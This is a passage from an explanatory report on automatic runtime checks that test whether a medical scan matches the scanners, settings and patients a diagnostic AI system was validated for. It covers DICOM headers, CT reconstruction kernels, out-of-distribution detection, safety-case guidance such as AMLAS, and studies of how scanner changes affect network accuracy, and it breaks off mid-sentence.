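# Checking at runtime that a medical scan fits the scanner and conditions an AI system was designed for

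## What a runtime check on a medical scan does

Hospitals use neural networks to help read medical images, for example to mark possible tumours on a chest scan or to move a suspected stroke to the top of a radiologist's list. Before selling such a network, its developers measure its accuracy on scans of particular kinds of patient, taken on particular machines at particular settings. A system's operating context is the set of scanners, settings, body parts, patients and clinical uses that its developers designed and tested it for. The measured accuracy may still hold outside that context, but nobody has tested whether it does.

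A runtime check is an automatic test that software applies to each incoming scan before anyone uses the network's output. Some of the scans it should catch are obviously the wrong kind of image. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of software for photographs of the retina, which can receive photographs of the outside of the eye or even chest X-rays by mistake. Harder cases look right at a glance, such as an adult chest scan from a scanner model that the developers never tried.

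Suppose a company sells a system that detects lung nodules, small spots in the lung that are occasionally early cancers, on CT scans, which are X-ray cross-sections of the body. The company tested it only on chest scans of adults, taken on scanners made by two manufacturers, A and B, with a soft reconstruction kernel (a filter that smooths the image) and slices at most 2.5 mm thick. Real products come with similar lists of conditions.

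### From the scanner to the radiologist

After a chest CT, the scanner sends the images to the hospital's image archive. The next steps vary between hospitals. *AI Interoperability in Imaging* (Genereaux, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a body that works on how hospital systems exchange data, describes a common arrangement in which the end of the scan triggers nodule detection. The software may have to wait until no new images have arrived for a while before it treats the scan as finished. A managing program then assigns the job, the AI application fetches the images and runs the neural network on them, and the result goes to the archive. The radiologist's viewer shows the result beside the original scan.

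A check can run at several points on this path. The managing program can apply one before the network runs. Genereaux and colleagues list, among the conditions for starting a job, whether the case falls within the algorithm's labelled use. The AI application can also do the checking and return an error, for which the white paper proposes the wording "Input image did not meet AI specs". Some checks need the network's output. *Artificial intelligence for ophthalmic vessel segmentation* (Wu, Tang and Zhao, 2026) recommends checks before and after running a network that traces blood vessels in the eye. Beforehand, software should verify properties such as image type, resolution and focus. Afterwards, it should look for implausible tracings, such as a vessel labelled as both artery and vein.

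In what the white paper calls a serial workflow, the images pass through the AI application on the way to their destination, which may never receive the originals if the application fails. A check in a serial workflow must therefore pass the images on even when it rejects them for analysis, or the patient's scan won't reach its destination. In a parallel workflow, the originals travel separately.

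### How the scanner shapes the pixels

A CT scanner measures from many angles how much of an X-ray beam the body absorbs, and a computer reconstructs cross-sections from those measurements. The pixel values are in Hounsfield units, a scale with water at 0 and air at −1000. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* (Kohli, Summers and Geis, 2017) points out that almost no other kind of medical imaging has a standard grey scale like this. The same tissue can therefore look brighter on one MRI machine than on another.

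The Hounsfield scale fixes a tissue's average brightness but not its texture. Texture depends on the patient's size and movement, the hardware, and the acquisition settings that staff choose when they take and reconstruct a scan. These settings include dose and slice thickness in CT and the pulse sequence in MRI. A lower dose means fewer X-ray photons and a grainier image. A thick slice averages more tissue into each pixel, which reduces grain but can blend a small nodule into the air around it. Very thin slices are grainier. Higashibori, Fukumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a deep-learning-based lung nodule detection system*, found that some faint nodules disappeared in the noise of 0.25 mm slices, though the software had marked at least one of them on 1 mm and 5 mm slices.

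The next setting to check is the reconstruction kernel, the filter used to turn raw CT measurements into an image. Sharp kernels preserve fine edges but amplify noise, while smooth kernels reduce noise but blur edges. The best kernel for a human reader is not always the best for software. According to *Assessing the influence of kernel selection on chest computed tomography image quality*, earlier research favoured sharp kernels for assessing lung nodules, while smooth kernels did better in computer-aided detection.

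Dose and reconstruction kernel alone can change how a scan looks. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* used 100 low-dose chest scans from a single scanner model. It added noise to the raw measurements to imitate 25% and 10% of the original dose, then reconstructed each scan at every dose level with a smooth, a medium and a sharp kernel. This produced nine versions of every nodule that differed visibly in texture, although all nine came from the same patient and machine.

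Kernel names are little help in matching kernels across scanners. Jordan and Misseldine (2025), in *Quantitative CT reconstruction kernel harmonization for multi‐site lung cancer screening*, scanned test objects on six scanner models from three manufacturers and measured how much fine detail each kernel preserved and how coarse or fine its noise was. Their reference was a GE kernel named Chest. Its nearest equivalents were named Br36f and Br41f on the Siemens machines and C on the Philips machine. For most of the scanners in the hospital network they studied, they could not tell from the documentation which kernel had the recommended sharpness, so they had to measure it. "Soft kernel", in the invented detector's list, describes a physical property, so someone has to translate it into the kernel labels used by each scanner family.

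Hospitals also use different scan settings for the same clinical task. *CT acquisition protocols in lung cancer screening*, a worldwide survey, found slice thicknesses from 0.625 to 1.50 mm, with 43 of 67 responses including 1.00 mm, and kernels that varied greatly. All of those thicknesses would pass the invented detector's limit of 2.5 mm, but it is much less clear how many of the kernels would pass.

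### What the DICOM header holds

Nearly all radiology images use the DICOM format, which combines the pixels with a header, a list of named fields about the patient, the examination and the machine. In Kohli and colleagues' examples, the patient's name and number come from the hospital's record system, the study description ("CT BRAIN W/O") from the radiology department's scheduling software, and the image dimensions (512 rows, 512 columns) from the scanner. For the invented detector, the useful fields would be manufacturer, patient age, body part, slice thickness and kernel.

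Kohli and colleagues report that some header fields hold incorrect values, some are empty, and some hold proprietary data. Descriptions also vary between centres. For example, one centre labels an MRI for rectal cancer "MRI Pelvis Without Contrast" and another labels it "MRI Rectal Cancer Staging". These problems matter little to a radiologist, who can see what the image shows, but software that relies on these fields has no other way to tell.

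The DICOM standard allows some fields to be empty or missing. Type 1 fields must hold a value, type 2 fields must be present but may be empty, and type 3 fields are optional. DICOM (2024) makes the manufacturer's name type 2. In the CT image table of DICOM (2016), the kernel is a free-text label of type 3, so a scanner may leave it out. DICOM (2026) defines standard kernel groups, including SOFT_TISSUE, LUNG and BONE, and makes them compulsory, but it does so in its description of reconstruction protocols.

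### Training data, test data and two kinds of check

Developers divide the scans they use, called the development data, into training data and test data. The network learns from the training data, and the developers use the test data to measure how well it learned. The two sets must not overlap, because a network can do well on scans it was trained on and badly on new ones. For tests meant for a regulator, Genereaux and colleagues exclude any record that the developer has already used to train, validate or test the application.

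The data used to train a network can differ a good deal from the data used to test it. *Improved Consistency of Lung Nodule Categorization in CT Scans* describes a network that computes thin slices from thick ones. Its developers trained it on 28,628 chest CT images from four scanner models, 64% of them from a single Siemens model, and tested it on 83 scans from a separate public collection. If a hospital sends in a scan from a scanner model that is well represented in the training data but absent from the test data, the network may well process it accurately, but the reported accuracy does not cover that scan. This is why the invented detector's list is based on what the company tested.

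A header check compares fields in the DICOM header with a written list of permitted values. If the list excludes manufacturer C and 5 mm slices, a scan with either one fails, and the reason is easy to see. The check is reliable only if the header is accurate and the list contains the right values.

A comparison check measures how far a scan's pixels or features lie from those of the development data. It usually does this by computing a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the image, and measuring the distance from that vector to the vectors of the development scans. The numbers can be direct measurements, such as the average brightness of the lungs, the amount of grain and the sharpness of edges, or several hundred values from inside a network. A large distance suggests that the scan is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source or population than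 the development data.

OOD is a loose term. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for detecting OOD images, has a separate category for covariate shift, in which the things to recognise stay the same and only the appearance of the images changes. For the nodule detector, a chest scan with a sharp kernel would be a covariate-shifted input, while a knee scan would be OOD in the stricter sense. The knee scan is easier to detect, so a check that reliably catches knee scans may still miss chest scans with a sharp kernel.

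Header checks and pixel checks miss different problems. A scan of a fifteen-year-old on a permitted scanner fails the header check on age, though its pixels may look normal. Genereaux and colleagues mention a replacement X-ray plate that changes the images slightly, but enough to throw off an AI application. The header values that are checked may not change, so a header check can miss the problem. Regularly running the application on stored control cases with known answers would also miss it, because those cases never pass through the new plate.

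A new plate is also a small case of drift, a change over time in the scans a deployed system receives or in its performance. The white paper lists likely causes, such as a new scanner, new firmware, a new scanning protocol, or a hospital starting to treat children. A runtime check assesses one scan at a time, so detecting drift requires looking at its results over weeks.

After the check, the system can run the network as usual, run it and attach a warning, withhold the output, or send the scan to a person for review. Genereaux and colleagues suggest marking results as "suspect" or "confirm manually" while an application is under suspicion. Wu and colleagues propose rejecting images outside the validated range or sending them to a human, with the reason for the failure recorded. Withholding the output and sending the scan for review have nearly the same effect on the patient if a radiologist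 reads every scan anyway, but the effects differ if the network's output decides which patients get attention first or whether they get it at all.

### Context, quality and correctness

A runtime check of the kind described here tests whether a scan is inside the operating context. People who call a scan "unsuitable" may mean that it is outside this context, but they may also mean that its quality is poor or that the network's answer is wrong. The check doesn't test for either of these, though its result is easily misread as if it did.

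Higashibori and colleagues found that a commercial nodule detector, used at more than 200 institutions, detected more nodules on scans outside its manufacturer's recommendations than on scans within them. The manufacturer recommends chest scans of adults without contrast dye, with a lung kernel and 5 mm slices. On the recommended 5 mm slices from 63 patients, the software found 150 of 188 nodules (79.8%). On 1 mm slices from the same patients, it found 172 (91.5%). The thinner slices also have better spatial resolution, so a strict header check would have rejected good images on which the detector missed fewer nodules. However, false marks rose from 2.8 to 5.2 per scan on the 1 mm slices, and a hospital might reasonably prefer to reject them for that reason. The gain is also somewhat uncertain because the study came from a single hospital and the radiologists had compiled the list of true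 nodules mainly from the 1 mm slices.

A program can also miss a lesion on a scan that passes a check on scanner and protocol. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) excluded poor-quality scans, then ran another commercial program on 300 screening scans from one scanner, each in four versions with different kernels and slice thicknesses. In one 65-year-old man, the program did not mark the most worrying lesion in any version, because it classed anything above 30,000 cubic millimetres as a mass and ignored it. Changing the settings would not have helped, and a check on scanner and protocol would not have flagged the scan.

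Another case shows the effect of the kernel. The program found the important nodule in all four versions of a 69-year-old woman's scan. With a medium-soft kernel it labelled the nodule solid, as the radiologists had, but with a sharp kernel it labelled the same nodule calcified, which removed it from the class of nodules considered a cancer risk in the study. The sharp images were still good enough for the radiologists, who used that kernel to measure nodule volumes. For the invented detector, this would be a good-quality scan from a permitted manufacturer that fell outside the context on only one field and still got a wrong answer.

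Broader tests show the same pattern as these single cases. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that networks that outline organs and lesions did well on some scans from a shifted source and failed on some from the familiar source. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that distance from the training data does not reliably predict whether a diagnosis is correct. Typically, methods that measure distance were better at spotting OOD images, and methods that use the network's own confidence were better at spotting wrong answers. A hospital that wants to catch both problems probably needs both kinds of method. Image quality also needs its own test, so Wu and colleagues list "supported devices" and "gradability" (whether an image is good enough to assess) as separate items.

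### False alarms and AUC

Researchers who evaluate a check usually report its false alarm rate, which is the share of suitable scans that it wrongly flags. Suppose the hospital with the invented detector takes 210 chest scans in a week, of which 200 are suitable. The check flags 10 of the suitable scans and 8 of the 10 unsuitable ones. Its false alarm rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. But more than half of the flags that staff see, 10 of 18, are false, because suitable scans are so much more common than unsuitable ones.

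A comparison check produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a scan fails. The AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on that threshold, is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A positive case is an unsuitable scan for a runtime check but a patient with the disease for a diagnostic network, so the two AUCs measure different things.

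A check might give four suitable scans distance scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three unsuitable scans scores of 4, 6 and 9. Of the twelve possible pairs of one suitable and one unsuitable scan, the unsuitable scan scores higher in all but one (4 against 5), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. With a threshold of 3.5, the check flags all three unsuitable scans and one of the four suitable ones, a false alarm rate of 25%. With a threshold of 5.5, it raises no false alarms but misses one unsuitable scan. The AUC is the same for both thresholds, so a hospital can't use it to choose between them.

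## The safety argument for the check, and where the permitted conditions are written down

To choose a threshold, a hospital has to know how many unsuitable scans it can accept missing, which depends on what else would protect the patient. Safety engineers work through such questions in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and rail.

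### From test results to the next scan

Developers of medical AI often publish an accuracy figure and leave readers to infer the safety argument. Picardi and colleagues (2019) wrote out that argument for a system that diagnoses eye disease from scans of the retina. They pointed out that its performance claim holds only in a defined operating environment, so both the definition of that environment and the data need their own justification. This mattered because the system made far more errors on scans from a second type of scanner until its developers retrained part of it. A companion paper by Picardi and Habli, *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, explores a reusable template for such arguments. They want the template to make the clinical context clear as well as show that a system meets or exceeds some performance measure.

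The safety argument for the invented nodule detector would start with the company's test, where the detector found enough of the nodules with few enough false marks. The test scans were a fair sample of the kinds on the company's list, so the detector should do about as well on other scans that fit the list. The scan that has just arrived fits the list, so the radiologist can expect about the measured accuracy on it.

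The company can collect evidence about its test scans before it sells the detector, but not about scans that haven't been taken yet. For those, it must either assume that hospitals will send only suitable scans or have software check each one. A runtime check provides evidence only about whether each new scan is suitable. If the test scans were a poor sample, for example because nearly all came from one hospital, even a perfect check wouldn't fix the safety argument. The argument's conclusion is also about average performance, so the detector will still miss some nodules on scans that meet every condition.

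### Monitoring and response in AMLAS

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a general method for writing safety arguments. They developed it at the University of York for machine learning in cars, factories and hospitals. Developers build the safety case in six stages, from defining its scope to deploying the system, and each stage has a template for its part of the argument.

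The scope comes first because the top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements "in the defined environment". Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a cancer screening system whose images may come from different types of X-ray device or different configurations of one type. Performance may vary with these, so the developers must define which types and configurations are allowed. They must also record how closely an independent clinician will scrutinise the output.

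At the deployment stage, AMLAS requires developers to monitor the key assumptions about the system and its environment for as long as it operates. It also requires a way to limit the risk if an assumption fails. The guidance illustrates this with a pedestrian detector designed for daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver if the level falls below a set value. A header check works in much the same way, testing a condition that somebody wrote down in advance.

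The template turns these duties into two claims. Claim G6.8 is that the system's design provides sufficient monitoring of erroneous inputs, erroneous outputs and failed assumptions. Claim G6.9 is that the system responds acceptably when monitoring reveals one of these. An acceptable response might be switching to a backup component or to a reduced mode of operation that is still safe. The developers have to argue for both claims, because a warning doesn't protect anyone if it only goes into a log that nobody reads.

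For the nodule detector, the company might gather evidence for G6.8 by running the check on a few hundred scans with sharp kernels, thick slices or child patients and counting how many it flags. The evidence for G6.9 would have to come from the radiologist's screen. If the software refuses a scan, the viewer must show that the detector did not analyse it. An empty results panel would be dangerous because it looks the same as a result with no nodules.

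Both claims depend on a list of the errors that the developers expect. AMLAS calls for a separate justification that this list is sufficient. If nobody thought of a change in the detector hardware, for example, the company could show that it monitors everything on its list well and still have no protection against the replacement X-ray plate described earlier.

AMLAS suggests a comparison check only in a note, where Hawkins and colleagues write that statistical techniques can monitor inputs to make sure they stay close to the training data. AMLAS marks its requirements with the word "shall" and uses notes only for clarification, so a developer could follow the method by monitoring the written assumptions with a header check and no comparison check. The note also mentions only training data, so a check based on it would accept a scan from a scanner model that is common in the training data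 but missing from the test data.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the method, reorganises the deployment stage. It replaces the two separate claims from 2021, about monitoring and response, with a single claim (G6.4) that a process running through the system's life will ensure that violations of the deployment assumptions are "acceptably managed". Developers record those assumptions in a log, including which inputs they expect and how they will identify use outside the component's safe scope. For a runtime check, the 2021 claims are probably more useful, because a maker can easily describe how it will manage violations without showing that it can detect them.

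Paterson and colleagues suggest using the log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. But even a complete log can't show that a monitor works, and they list how to build suitable monitoring mechanisms as an open question for the method. They also say that monitors must match the description of the operating environment, which makes a complete description more important.

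They also separate monitoring during use from a slower review of whether the original safety requirements still make sense. The need for this review arose with a prostate cancer decision-support system, already in clinical use, to which a team had applied AMLAS. The team found that its original analysis had missed a hazard, in which the system correctly classified a sample as positive but marked too little of the tissue. A check on incoming images would probably not have revealed this, because the fault was in the output.

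England's health service has its own supplement to AMLAS, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023). It tells makers to define the intended use and its limitations from the start, so that nobody extends the system to unsafe uses. It also says that a network given data unlike any it has processed before should still be able to make a prediction or flag a safety warning. The maker and the hospital have to agree how they will share the monitoring, because the maker will not always be on site. If a maker claims it can monitor the system without the hospital's help, NHS Digital advises asking for clear evidence.

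The supplement is less clear about how to prove that a system can cope with drift. Its text places the proof in the part of the AMLAS argument about monitoring and response, but its summary table places it in the part about tests on planned scenarios before deployment. A maker who followed the table could formally meet the drift requirement by running those tests, without installing a monitor.

### If the limits are too loose or the check is unreliable

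A check can only enforce the limits it is given. Suppose the company had written "chest CT of adults, manufacturers A and B" and forgotten to mention the kernel, although all of its test scans had a soft one. Scans with sharp kernels would pass. The check would be working as designed, with a low false alarm rate, but radiologists would be relying on an accuracy figure measured only on scans with soft kernels.

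A list that limits every field can still permit combinations the company never tested. Suppose a later version of the list permits two manufacturers, three kernels and four slice thicknesses, which makes 24 combinations. The company could have tested only eight of them and still have covered every manufacturer, kernel and thickness at least once. A header check that looks at one field at a time would also pass the 16 untested combinations.

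Developers can support a limit by testing the network under worsening conditions until it fails. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, developers add increasing amounts of artificial fog to test images for a network that recognises road signs. The network stops meeting its safety requirement at a fog level of 0.5, so if fog in normal driving stays below that level, the developers can argue that the requirement holds. A CT developer could similarly add noise to scans and set the minimum dose at the point where the detector starts to miss too many nodules. Paterson and colleagues also plan tests that combine difficult conditions, such as fog and low light, which would leave fewer combinations untested. They accept that complete coverage is unlikely for most real systems.

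The opposite mistake is to set limits too tightly. The commercial nodule detector described earlier found more nodules on 1 mm slices than on the 5 mm slices its manufacturer recommends, so a check that strictly enforced the recommendation would reject the scans on which the detector found more.

AMLAS sets a very high standard for the check's reliability. Hawkins and colleagues explain G6.8 as requiring that monitoring will identify any behaviour that could violate a safety requirement. But a comparison check with a threshold will nearly always miss some unsuitable scans. In the example week given earlier, the check flagged 8 of 10, so over 50 such weeks it would miss 100. "Sufficient" monitoring must therefore mean less than perfect monitoring, and the only sensible way to decide how much less is to estimate the harm from the missed scans.

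Suppose, using invented rates, that on suitable scans the detector finds one important nodule in every 200 scans that the radiologist alone would have missed. On unsuitable scans, the radiologist is reassured when the detector marks nothing, and misses one extra nodule in every 50 scans. Over the 50 weeks, the check stops 400 unsuitable scans, which prevents 8 missed nodules. It also wrongly stops 500 suitable scans, which leads to 2.5 missed nodules that the detector would have found. At these rates the check is clearly worth having, because it prevents a net 5.5 missed nodules.

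Now suppose the detector is only slightly worse outside its context and causes one extra miss in every 500 unsuitable scans. The same check prevents 0.8 missed nodules but still causes 2.5, so patients would be better off without it. The check's error rates are the same in both cases, so a maker can't show that monitoring is sufficient from the check's performance alone. The maker also needs to know how badly the detector does on the scans the check is meant to stop.

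The check needs its own evidence. A header check is ordinary software, and a tester can feed it a few hundred headers and confirm that it accepts and rejects the right ones. A comparison check is harder to vouch for because its definition of a normal scan comes from data. If it caught 80% of unsuitable scans in its maker's tests, that figure applies to the kinds of unsuitable scan in those tests, and a hospital may send it other kinds. The check was supposed to address the risk that the AI system's test results don't hold for the next scan, but its own test results carry the same risk, as would those of another check of the same type.

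A different kind of safeguard can help, and in most hospitals this is a radiologist who reads the scan anyway. Under AMLAS, developers can count this human oversight when they decide how much safety the network itself must provide, but they should also account for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. A radiologist who knows that the software rejects unsuitable scans may trust its answers more on the scans it accepts. An unsuitable scan that the check missed could then do more harm than it would have without the check.

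### What product documents say

Anyone writing a header check needs a list of permitted values and would naturally look for it in the product's documentation. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) examined what makers had published about 14 AI products for radiology. All 14 carried the CE mark that the EU requires for sale and belonged to class IIb, a medium-to-high risk category. Fehr and colleagues used each product's public documents to answer 55 questions and gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 point. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points, with a median of 29.1%.

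The makers did best on intended use. All 14 at least partly described the images their product accepts, but some left out details that a check would need. The public documents for Siemens Healthineers' AI-RAD Companion Prostate MR omitted the required magnetic field strength and pulse sequences. The public documents for SenseTime's SenseCare Chest DR Pro, which reads chest X-rays, did not specify whether it accepts frontal views, side views or both. DICOM has header fields for field strength and X-ray view, so a check could easily have tested either if the makers had published the permitted values.

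There was even less documentation of scanners. Only two of the 14 products had any public information about the scanners that produced their training data, and in both cases the maker named the manufacturers but not the scanner models. Only the breast-screening company Vara had published performance results for scanners from several manufacturers. According to a publication on the nodule detector Veye Lung Nodules, its evaluation had covered one site and one scanner, and the product needed further study.

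Half of the products came with some warning about where they might not work, but no maker covered patient groups, clinical settings and device models together. Some warnings were specific enough for software to check. The maker of CAD4TB, which looks for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, limits its use in children to those above four years old, which software could check against the age field in the header. Other warnings need interpretation, such as Vara's mention that its data might underrepresent elderly women. This is useful for a doctor to know, but it doesn't include an age above which software should refuse a scan.

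Fehr and colleagues reviewed only publicly available documents, which they collected in January 2023. They spent at most ten minutes on each maker's website, and only one person scored the answers. Makers may give buyers and regulators much more, and a hospital that has bought a product should have its full instructions for use. The review is therefore good evidence that an outsider can't reconstruct the operating context of most of these products, but weaker evidence about whether a customer can.

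Age is one of the simplest conditions to check. A 2021 review, *Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications for pediatric musculoskeletal radiology*, found that the available information explicitly mentioned use in children for only 3 of 17 AI products for bones and joints. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* (2026) cites surveys of AI devices that found unclear indications for children and inconsistent labelling of the intended patients. It adds that networks trained on adults frequently do worse on children, whose anatomy and diseases differ.

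If a product's documents don't mention children, the person who writes the check has to decide whether it should accept their scans. The safety argument is a reason to treat a child's scan as outside the context, because nobody has shown that the measured accuracy applies to it. A children's hospital that followed this rule would have few products to use, and its doctors might reasonably prefer to see the output with a warning.

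A hospital can also fill some of the gaps itself. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, recommend that hospitals test a new AI tool on local scans before it influences any decision, much as they test a new scanner on arrival. The test set should include enough cases from each group of patients the hospital serves, and the hospital should reject the tool if it fails. If the nodule detector's documents don't mention manufacturer C, a hospital that owns a C scanner could run the detector on a few hundred of its own scans with confirmed diagnoses. A good result would justify adding C to that hospital's list only. Mahmood and colleagues also recommend that hospitals consider repeating the tests whenever the imaging equipment, software or patient population changes.

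The article also lists what makers should disclose, including the age, sex, body mass index and race of the patients in the development data and the type of equipment that produced the images. It recommends that makers state the performance to expect on a reference set of scans and how far a local result may depart from it. It also recommends that they identify parts of the hospital's workflow that could affect the output and provide tools to monitor them. Four of its many authors worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but the article is a commentary, not FDA policy.

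### What is law and what is advice

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the maker's instructions to include, where appropriate, specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the training and test data. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls those data.

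Neither article mentions runtime checks. A hospital could try to meet its duty with staff training, a rule in the scheduling software or a header check. "Representative" is also an awkward standard for a single scan, since the word normally describes a collection. A maker might well satisfy Article 13 by describing its test data in general terms without listing the permitted scanners, which would leave the hospital with nothing definite to check.

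These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start dates, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported on 29 July 2026 that its changes were in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The previous date was 2 August 2027. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that an earlier proposal would have moved medical devices to a different part of the Act. The final text didn't move them, so makers will have to meet both the Act's high-risk requirements and the EU's existing medical device rules.

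Those device rules already apply. One relevant rule, described by Fehr and colleagues, requires a maker to submit a report on its clinical investigation, and a summary later becomes public. The rules set few requirements for what the summary must contain. Fehr and colleagues found only 4 of the 14 products in the EU's public device database, and the entries had no information on how the makers had designed, developed or tested the products.

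In the United States, the FDA decides which uses a maker may market a device for, and it can limit the equipment used with the device. It authorised one system that detects diabetic eye disease for use with a single camera model, which gives a check an unambiguous rule. But doctors are generally free to use a device in ways the FDA did not clear, known as off-label use. Mahmood and colleagues list off-label use among the causes of malfunction and give the example of using adult tools on children. Recommendations in FDA guidance documents don't bind makers the way a statute does. At the time of their review, Fehr and colleagues found no US legal duty to publish product information, although an FDA action plan called for more openness towards users.

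Mahmood and colleagues contrast this with mammography, and propose the US Mammography Quality Standards Act as a model for AI tools. The Act requires breast-screening facilities to test their equipment on arrival and regularly afterwards, and to compare their readings with biopsy results every year.

In May 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for American radiologists, approved a standard for imaging AI, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The college wrote it with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry* reports that the standard covers choosing AI tools, evaluating them before deployment, monitoring their performance afterwards and protecting patient privacy. It is written for hospital administrators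 and IT staff as well as doctors.

The American College of Radiology's parameter is advisory. Its announcement describes steps that imaging facilities "can follow", and those that do can earn a designation as a recognised centre for healthcare AI. AMLAS, its NHS supplement and the recommendations of the UK's Royal College of Radiologists are also guidance. A hospital can use evaluation before deployment to find out which of its scanners belong on the permitted list, and monitoring afterwards to detect a fall in performance over several months. But it could do both and still have nothing in place to stop the AI system from processing a scan from a machine the hospital never evaluated.

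## Experiments on what a change of scanner does to a network's output

A scan from a machine the hospital never evaluated may cause no harm or a great deal, depending on how the network responds to it. Researchers have measured that response by changing the scanner or its settings and recording the network's output.

### Two results from 2018

The retinal system in the safety argument described earlier reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use reflected near-infrared light to show the layers of the retina in cross-section. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system's two networks. A segmentation network labels each part of the scan with a tissue type, and a classification network uses the resulting map to recommend how urgently a specialist should see the patient. The recommendation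 was wrong for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned with the same type of Topcon machine used for the training scans.

The team then tested the system on 116 patients scanned with a machine from another maker, Heidelberg Engineering, and 46.6% of its recommendations were wrong. The segmentation network had labelled unfamiliar-looking structures as extra layers of retina. The team retrained that network with 152 added scans from the Heidelberg machine and left the classification network unchanged. The error rate on the same patients fell to 3.4%, or four patients.

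The retrained system did well on the same Heidelberg scans, so it is very unlikely that the original system did badly on them because these patients were harder to diagnose. On a third type of machine, the original system was wrong for 16.4% of 61 scans, a far lower rate than on the Heidelberg machine. A header check that refuses every unlisted scanner therefore treats quite different risks alike. De Fauw and colleagues also ran five copies of the segmentation network side by side. The copies' outputs differed strongly on the Heidelberg scans, and the team suggested that such differences could serve as an automatic quality control.

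In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system that a chest X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of test images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 99.98% from Mount Sinai Hospital and 95.59% from an Indiana network. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but the network could also identify the hospital system from most other regions of the image alone. Within Mount Sinai, a second network separated X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the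 images by hand.

This is encouraging for comparison checks, which rely on a scan's source leaving a trace in its pixels, but a diagnostic network can use the same trace as a shortcut. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. Zech and colleagues then built training sets with chosen pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal at the two hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its AUC was 0.899 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but 0.641 on those from Indiana.

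### What comparing a scan with itself adds

The pneumonia rates also show why comparing hospitals is a poor way to measure the effect of a scanner, since the patients differ as well as the machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports the scores that an AI system gave to mammograms, with higher scores for more suspicious images. The median was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. After adjustment for age, breast density and several other factors, the average on Philips machines was still about 10 points lower than on the others. The machines probably contribute to a gap this large, but different women had their mammograms on each make, and statistical adjustment removes only the effects of recorded differences between them.

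*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, found smaller differences, with AUCs from 0.895 on GE machines to 0.927 on Siemens machines. The Philips result, 0.900, came from a single breast centre, so the effect of the machine can't be separated from that of the centre. If a machine lowers every woman's score by the same amount, the AUC doesn't change because the ranking stays the same, but a fixed cut-off for recalling women will miss more cancers.

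Comparisons between hospitals can miss a real effect as well as suggest a false one. In *TriALS* (2026), a benchmark for outlining liver tumours on CT, scans from centres in Egypt and China and from a third, external site differed in noise and resolution, but the accuracy of the outlines did not differ significantly on one of the tasks. That test compared the overall scores of six or seven competing teams rather than results for individual patients, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

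A paired experiment avoids these problems by comparing two versions of one patient's scan. CT makes this easy for some settings, such as the kernel, because a computer can reconstruct the same raw measurements twice without giving the patient any more radiation. The anatomy, disease and breathing are identical in both versions, so any difference in the network's output must come from the kernel. Researchers can see that the output changed without knowing the correct diagnosis, but they need the diagnosis to tell which output was right. *Are Quantitative Features of Lung Nodules Reproducible* (2019) applied this design to 23 chest scans, producing 320 versions of each by combining four doses, ten kernels and eight slice thicknesses.

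Comparing scans of the same patient from different machines is harder, because the patient would need a second CT scan. Researchers mostly use either phantoms, which are test objects built to look like a body on a scan, or pathology slides, because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on several machines.

### One raw scan, two kernels

In the preprint *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (June 2026), Soliman applied the paired design to a freely available nodule detector. The scans came from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study, and each pair was a soft (Siemens kernel B30f) and a sharp (B80f) reconstruction of the same raw data. The detector found and measured 155 nodules in both versions.

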